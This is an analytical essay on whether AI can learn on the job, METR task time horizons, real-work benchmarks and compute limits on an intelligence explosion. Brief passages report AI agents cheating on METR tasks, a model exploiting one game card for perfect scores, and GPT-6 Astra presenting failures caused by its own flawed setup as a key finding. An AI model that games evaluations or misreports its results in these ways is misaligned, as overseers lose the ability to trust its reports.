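The clearest evidence of how fast note-taking has improved comes from the board game Earthborne Rangers. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and experienced players take two to four hours to play the segment tested. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes. They kept losing cards to avoidable "fatigue", 2.1 a round compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the available card decks.

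Epoch AI then gave the models an experienced player's advice. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, which supports Patel's saxophone analogy, since good instructions did not make them good players. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

Newer models do learn from playing the game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best result in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best result when it plays only twice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since become the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

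The human comparison comes from 13 people who played under similar conditions and were paid $30 an hour plus bonuses. Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two. The players knew the first playthroughs would not count, so their improvement may look larger than it was. The models may therefore be even closer to people than the title suggests.

Ten playthroughs take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, so the test is roughly comparable to the first week in a job. The game also has fixed rules and a clear score, which can matter a lot. For example, Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI has since banned the card.

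Notes have also helped with practical tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents an external memory for storing corrections and the results of their work, while their weights stayed fixed. With this memory, one model, Mistral Large, succeeded on its first try 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed collection of documents. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

Storing lessons as notes instead of changing the weights protects a model's old skills, but the notes can still interfere with other tasks by misleading the model. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one family of programming errors can later appear in the instructions for unrelated tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can keep learning through memory, without changes to the weights, yet concedes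 that current agents don't reliably improve over long deployments.

### Retraining and updating the weights

Another route is to retrain the model regularly on what its copies have learned at work. Kokotajlo imagined developers doing this every week and eventually every day. The principle can work for Bosch's maintenance models, where Feuerriegel found that methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining or a separate model for each configuration. But those models only predict maintenance needs, and retraining a language model would have to preserve thousands of skills. An AI company would also have to keep one client's secrets out of a model that serves the client's competitors.

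A model can also update its weights while it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping past attempts in context. The study tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, using office-style apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. It scored only the 16 attempts the model made at each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

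They tested two ways of changing the weights. Reinforcement learning makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Self-distillation trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the best method of choosing what to keep in context.

| Method | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
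|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

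Most of the improvement came from context, which supports Lambert's view. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average by only 2.2 points, though the gain ranged from 1.1 to 6.3 points with other ways of choosing what to keep. With past attempts in its context, the model increasingly submitted database answers without running a query first, and reinforcement learning reversed this.

The database series was twice as long as the others, and it was the only one where reinforcement learning alone outperformed context alone, though only slightly. Weight updates may therefore become more valuable as experience accumulates, but a single series is weak evidence. A 9-billion-weight model may also use its context less well than the leading models.

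### How many examples does a model need?

Learning on the job also requires sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. Some language models in 2024 were trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 50,000 times as many words. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because people also learn from what they see and do, and no person learns as many subjects as a model.

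The comparison also gives little evidence about how quickly a trained model learns something new. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline to carry out a solution. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still names how quickly people master new video games as a key difference from AI. That difference no longer holds for these small games, though it may for larger ones.

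The gap is clearer when learning has to change the weights. The reinforcement learning in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment compares 16 attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all of them earn the same reward. An employee often gets one attempt and a remark from a colleague. Greenblatt thinks that people learn from such experience by working out what went well or badly, and that models are worse at both judging their own work and learning from each judgement. Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, which better training can reduce.

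AI companies can also make up for poor sample efficiency with scale. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, ten thousand copies doing similar work can collect them quickly, and every copy can then use what the model learns from them. This works for skills that many offices share, but not for the macrophage example, because one lab has a limited number of slides.

### What would show that the gap has closed?

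Patel's own test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands the podcast and its audience as well as a human editor would. A firm could run a controlled version by giving the same new assignments to two copies of one model, one with six months of experience at the firm and one without. Editors would grade the results alongside those of a person hired six months earlier, without knowing which was which. Both copies should be the same model because otherwise an upgrade could be mistaken for learning.

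The new copy should also get the firm's documents. If it then did as well as the experienced copy and the human employee, Lambert would be right that most of the problem was missing information. If the new copy fell behind while the experienced copy kept up with the employee, the experienced copy would have learned something the documents did not contain. Repeating older assignments would show whether it had also lost any skills.

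The tests so far are much shorter or measure something else. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. This result supports Patel's view that strong models still fall short of ordinary employees, but it doesn't show that they fall short because they fail to learn on the job.

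Products have mostly taken the route that Lambert and Mowshowitz expected. OpenAI (2026) said in September that its always-on agents, called dots, are built on existing model and agent capabilities, so they are not a new kind of learner. Research on the problem continues. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) covers a transcript, attributed to the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in which continual learning is described as central to the company's work. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

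In November 2026 Patel still said that GPT-6 could not be the podcast's video editor, but he expected superintelligence by 2030 because of progress in automating AI research. On the board game, within about five months, models went from learning nothing to learning almost as much as people. Patel's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 years therefore seems too long for work with clear feedback. An editor's work rarely has a score, and nobody has yet published a six-month test of how well models learn such work.

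## What else can the strongest AI systems not yet do?

No one has yet run a six-month test, so the best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can finish. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs, because a model may take only minutes to do a job that takes a programmer all day.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

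1. METR pays software, machine-learning and security specialists to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers re-score any attempt in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

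The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Trying again therefore fixes only some failures, and a firm has to find out which of its tasks the model can do.

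The trend has been very steep.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The two Claude figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last one from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The first change made little difference, as most results stayed within the earlier margins of error when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January.

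Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. Faisal reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated them. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, exceeded the 24-hour prediction.

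### Why the measure is becoming hard to use

A test can't distinguish between strong models once they solve nearly everything in it. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of progress, models would take 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

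METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses much longer tasks. But according to Faisal, most of the figures for how long these tasks take humans are estimates. Measuring the times is slow and expensive. Having two people do each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than a year and a half for one full-time employee.

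Errors in the human times make individual time horizons less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis of the earlier tasks with different assumptions. Individual horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the recent pace, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its best people. The human times for the long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and recent progress would have been even faster than the chart shows.

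The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. This makes some of the older progress look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the gains in the table, which are all above 30 minutes.

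The more serious problem is that nearly all the earlier tasks involve software, come with complete instructions and have results that a program can check, which is rarely true of a week of real work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different time horizons.

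*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of this gap using figures from OpenAI and Google. On tasks from the companies' own work, the models' 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly 9 and 6 hours for the same models, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of that gap comes from how the figures are compared. The extrapolations convert scores on another index into time horizons that METR never measured. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than employees who know it well. Impossible tasks also make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests as described, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others. Still, these differences would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33, and OpenAI reports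 that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

If the horizon on the chart and the horizon at work both doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon at work would lag by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the horizon at work is rising more slowly than the one on the chart.

### Can AI choose good questions?

METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

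The models are also getting better at designing tests. A year ago METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so the fairest comparison would be with the share of human proposals that METR uses. There are too few tasks of this kind to support a trend.

Progress here may be slower partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

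Mathematics contains both kinds of work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), points out that machines took over calculation in the 20th century and much of algebra in the past 40 years, and are now taking over proof. That leaves people to choose which questions to ask and to invent new fields. AI's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect this argument, because a person posed that question in 1859.

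Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can find good questions without considering the bad ones, as mathematicians somehow do. He argues that searching through every possible question could never work, because more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could settle each in a microsecond would still not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out.

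That rules out blind search, but language models learn from what mathematicians have written, so the questions they produce first tend to resemble ones that people have found worth asking. Ord allows that models might pick up the skill just from training on mathematical texts. Mathematicians could test whether the resulting questions are any good by rating questions from models and from colleagues without knowing which were which.

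Ord also argues that finding the question can be at least half the work, because a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. This argument is less convincing, because a meaningless string of symbols of the same length contains just as many bits. The count therefore measures the question's length rather than the difficulty of finding it.

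Creating a new field is a much higher standard. Nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces, of four or more dimensions and of fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet no one had them for 2,000 years. Few mathematicians create a field like these. An AI that couldn't do so might still match an educated adult, and so count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. This limitation would matter for the long-run growth of knowledge, but it would not keep many people in work.

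### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programmers can check whether code runs, but they also care whether others can understand and change it. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure both. More than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, helped write its 150 original tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours of work per task.

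Each FrontierCode task gives an agent a real project and a problem to solve. Hidden tests check that the new code works, and a maintainer's criteria cover faults such as breaking other features or ignoring the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A solution fails if it has any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. Cognition says the benchmark accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than an older one, SWE-Bench Pro.

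In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition had released the month before. This was the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Models that can finish a week-long programming task about half the time therefore still fall well short of what maintainers want on many smaller tasks.

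The speed of improvement is hard to judge because Cognition has revised the benchmark twice since June. The benchmark also covers only part of a maintainer's job. The AI works on a problem someone else chose and is graded on a single change, but a project can deteriorate slowly through changes that each looked acceptable.

### Real work at a research institute

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards that apply to employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong tested newer models in November, and even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities fell short of these standards.

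Many of the failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed too much into its chart. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

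Hong and colleagues say that every one of these pieces of work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Suppose a task has 20 separate requirements. A model that meets each one 95% of the time produces fully acceptable work only 36% of the time. Raising 95% to 99% adds just 4 points to the average score, but it more than doubles the share of work that needs no correction, to 82%. Automation could therefore arrive quite suddenly, after a long period in which scores rise but people still check everything.

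Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but lowers the average score, which makes progress look slower than it is. In an earlier trial in February, AI failed every task that one senior researcher gave it, but the researcher did not expect it to still fail them all by the end of the decade.

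Epoch AI is also a single small institute that mostly does research and writing about AI, and its results may not apply to a bank or a hospital. Projects there end in a report or a chart, so the test provides little evidence about managing people, where success may depend on noticing that a colleague is about to quit.

In editing, AI can take over much of the job before it can do all of it. A sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an AI agent that matches Dwarkesh Patel's notes to the right moments in an interview, suggests edits based on a file of preferences and proposes clips. Patel then reviews the results. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent works, but it is plausible that software can narrow down hours of footage while a person decides what is worth publishing.

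### Robots in a factory and in a simulation

Physical work is also hard because objects can slip, bend or break when moved. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Because the robot did real work in a factory, the trial is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration.

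Whether 96% is enough depends on how serious a failure is. If the robot handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 25 minutes, so someone would have to stay nearby to help. To fail only once a shift, it would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. Packing parts is also a single, repetitive task in a place that engineers have arranged for it, unlike the work of an electrician, who faces different walls in every house.

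In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate on these tasks is probably between about 51% and 71%. The result is less reliable for predicting its performance on other tasks, because only ten were tested.

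Earlier robots needed software built for each job, so it is remarkable that a language model can do this at all. But a simulation can leave out worn joints, poor lighting and children who run in front of the robot. Roboticists call the resulting drop in real-world performance the sim-to-real gap. Cost and speed also matter. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt is too slow to compete with a laundry, even if it never fails.

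The two results suggest that humanoid robots are still far from doing most manual work, which is the starting point of Denain and Rivière's forecast. Because both are from the same month, they can't show how fast robots are improving.

### What earlier claims about missing abilities imply

People have often predicted that machines would not acquire some ability for a long time, and many of these predictions were wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated the world champion in 1997. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules, but Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010.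 Some recent claims have lasted only months, such as Epoch AI's finding in July 2026 that AI didn't get better at a board game with practice.

This record is a good reason not to treat any current gap as permanent, but it doesn't reliably show how long a particular gap will last, because people repeat the claims that failed and forget the ones that held up. Someone who said in 2004 that no machine would soon replace an electrician was right, but nobody quotes that prediction.

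AI systems have learned to do many things whose results a computer can check, such as playing chess, proving theorems and writing code. But they have also learned to write a sympathetic letter and imitate a novelist's style, which no computer can check, by learning from an enormous number of examples. Open-ended work is therefore hardest for AI when good examples are also scarce, or when nobody knows for years whether a decision was good. Choosing a research programme fits that description much better than drafting a report does.

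People have also made a second kind of mistake, assuming that a machine with one impressive ability will soon have the rest. Hofstadter made it about chess, and Hinton about reading scans. In Patel's discussion, Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says people repeatedly expect a feat such as solving hard mathematics to change everything, then find that the effect is smaller when AI achieves it. Millidge thinks this could continue if models became excellent at everything in a benchmark but never generalized beyond it. He considers that unlikely because training on some tasks already improves performance on others.

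John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, sees a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, who call it AGI, and then starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and work then gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weaker than theirs or it can't check its own output. He says it is hard to predict how many more times this will happen. He doesn't think a researcher becomes 100 times more productive because a model may write far more code than a person.

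## Could a shortage of compute stop AI from speeding up its own research?

Even if developers closed every gap described so far and AI could do all the thinking that AI research requires, it would still have to test its ideas by running experiments on chips. Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for training language models works, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other training that never reached a product used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its released models used the rest.

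AI could very suddenly make research labour plentiful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many expert researchers' work OpenAI's chips could do if AI matched the experts and cost no more to run than today's models. The chips that run OpenAI's models can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, which gives 20 million researchers. This figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that none of the chips are serving customers. But leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

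If the AI research workforce grew a thousandfold, the number of chips couldn't grow as fast, because new factories take years to build. Whether that workforce could start a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A thousand times as many researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, answer this with the same formula that economists use for tasks. It combines research labour and research compute into a single quantity, research effort. If the two have equal weights, and labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of

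(½ + ½ × 1,000ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* is again (σ − 1)/σ, and σ now measures how easily labour replaces compute.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve only twice as much, and a million times as many achieve barely more than that. At σ = 2.58, a thousand times as many achieve 330 times as much.

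More research effort doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas also get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

speed of improvement = constant × *A*ᵖ × (research effort)^λ.

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. The exponent *p* measures how past progress affects further progress. If *p* is 1, the same effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If *p* is lower, the percentage shrinks as the algorithms get better.

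Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to *A*. Growth accelerates if the speed of improvement rises more than in proportion to *A*. The condition for this depends on σ and, when σ is 1, on γ, compute's weight in research effort.

| σ | What happens to research effort as *A* grows | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | It reaches a ceiling | *p* > 1 |
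| Exactly 1 | It grows more slowly than *A* | *p* + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | It eventually grows in step with *A* | *p* + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, acceleration requires past progress to make further percentage gains easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to start an explosion.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a *p* of about zero. That makes *p* + λ about 1.4, so progress accelerates if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if compute's weight is less than about 28%. The weight is probably higher. If companies spend their money efficiently, it equals compute's share of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models.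 The estimates of λ and *p* are very uncertain, but they suggest that fixed compute could prevent an explosion even if σ is not below 1.

Without acceleration, progress would slow down but not stop. If *p* is zero and research effort stays at its ceiling, the algorithms improve by the same absolute amount each month. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes 18.

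### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of the AI laboratories OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and how the laboratories responded is evidence about σ.

In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee and spends three times as much on it. This is what one would expect if compute can easily replace people.

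Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment, so the compute needed for a useful experiment may grow with the size of the leading models. If the price of compute halves while training runs become ten times as large, an experiment of a given relative size costs five times as much. In the data, such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. If researchers could easily replace experiments, the laboratories should have shifted their spending towards researchers, but they shifted it towards experiments. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10.

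The estimate of σ is negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the upper end of the margin of error is about 0.7. Even at that value, unlimited labour could raise research effort only fivefold if compute stayed fixed.

The two results therefore differ on almost everything that matters to this question, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each laboratory used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every laboratory in every year. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true one was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed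 over time.

The assumption is especially awkward for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a laboratory can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect assuming this number, not measuring it. The assumption also puts the size of training runs on both sides of the equation they estimate, so the model's excellent fit, with 98% of the variation explained, is partly a result of the assumption itself.

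The basic model's estimate is sensitive to the method used. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as similar, but a small change in how they calculated the price of compute lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Using only the data since 2020 gives 1.49, with a margin of error that also includes values below 1.

A further weakness of both models is that their formula assumes σ is the same whether compute per researcher rises or falls. It rose at the laboratories between 2014 and 2024, but an explosion would sharply reduce it, and nobody has observed a laboratory with a thousand times its usual number of researchers.

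Whitfill and Wu argue that adding the size of training runs should not have changed the basic model's estimate if that model were right. The change therefore favours complements, though both models could be wrong. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call these findings inconclusive.

### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the case against the bottleneck. It predates Whitfill and Wu's estimates, and the best evidence then came from other industries, where σ ranges from about 0.45 to 0.87. If compute and researchers are given equal weight, these values imply that unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2 to 100, depending on σ. For US manufacturing, where σ is 0.7, the limit is about 5.

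Forethought considers any limit below tenfold implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could improve so many parts of the process. It estimates that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This judgement is based on conversations with AI researchers rather than measurements. A washing-machine factory may be a poor guide to AI research, but doubting the comparison doesn't establish the right value of σ.

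A laboratory can get more from its chips by running smaller experiments. If it can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest model, it can do a thousand times as many. Researchers already train a series of small models and extend the trend to larger ones. But a fixed reduction in the size of experiments increases the number they can run only once. To sustain an acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

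The value of some ideas also becomes clear only at scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Over five years, that compounds to a 98-fold improvement for the largest models and an 8-fold improvement for small ones, so a laboratory that looked only at small models would have missed more than nine tenths of the gain.

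Forethought has a strong answer to the claim that experiments must be near the size of the leading models. The number of such experiments that the world's chips can support has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year for chips and 4- to 5-fold for training runs, which implies that the number falls by about a quarter each year. If large experiments were strictly necessary and nothing could replace them, algorithmic progress should have slowed, yet algorithms kept improving.

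This makes a σ of zero hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out 0.5 or 0.7. The number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for some of the missing experiments. Larger training runs may also have made some improvements possible. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of progress from better algorithms can include gains that depended on growing compute and would not continue with a fixed number of chips.

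Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, designing clearer tests and stopping failing runs early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't capture this effect because their model treats all labour as equally good.

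Choosing experiments better helps only up to a point, however. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, running only those that will succeed would yield at most 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. Going further would require bigger improvements, or ones that need no large experiment. Chan and colleagues report that AI is already better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. That helps, but many ideas would still need testing.

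The most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train the same model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms would then increase both inputs. When *A* doubles, the laboratory has twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The condition for acceleration becomes *p* + λ > 1, even if the two inputs are strict complements. The estimates that Chan and colleagues use satisfy this condition.

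This would remove the bottleneck if training and running models became more efficient at the same rate, but they may not. Experiments mostly involve training models, while the AI systems doing the research are already trained and only need to be run. If running models comes to take a hundredth of the compute but training them still takes half, experiments will be scarce again. Some efficiency gains are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip. If that code already reaches half of the best possible performance, improving it can at most double its performance.

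The reply also works only while the laboratory keeps the ability of its experimental models constant. If it uses each gain to build a more capable model, its experiments have to become more ambitious too. Better algorithms then improve the experiments and the final training run equally, so the number of experiments per training run stays the same. The laboratory could avoid this for a time by making its existing AI researchers more efficient and more numerous, and building a smarter model later. A rapid rise in the number of AI researchers is therefore easier to achieve than a rapid rise in their ability.

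Forethought concludes that compute probably won't block the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop it later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. But compute may start to limit the early stages sooner than this suggests. Forethought favours a σ (the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute) between 0.83 and 1. With a thousand times the labour and the same compute, research effort rises only 10-fold if σ is 0.83, and 32-fold if it is 1.

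### How long does it take to train the next model?

Even unlimited chips would not make every experiment instant. Trammell points out that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires faster chips or better methods. According to Chan and colleagues, today's leading training runs take three months or more.

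This matters for their estimate of how fast an explosion could be. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, and they set aside limits on compute and data. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a doubling takes only about two weeks. This schedule would be impossible if each doubling needed a new model that took three months to train.

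Developers can improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by giving it further training on particular skills or improving the software that lets it use tools. Chan and colleagues mention these as ways around the delay but say it is unclear how much they can achieve.

Training could also become faster. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so an AI workforce could keep shortening them. But if a laboratory's methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. The more it uses the gain to shorten each round of training, the less it can use it to improve the model in that round.

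In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out how this delay affects an intelligence explosion. He calls the time from one round of improvement to the next the "generation time". Most models leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next.

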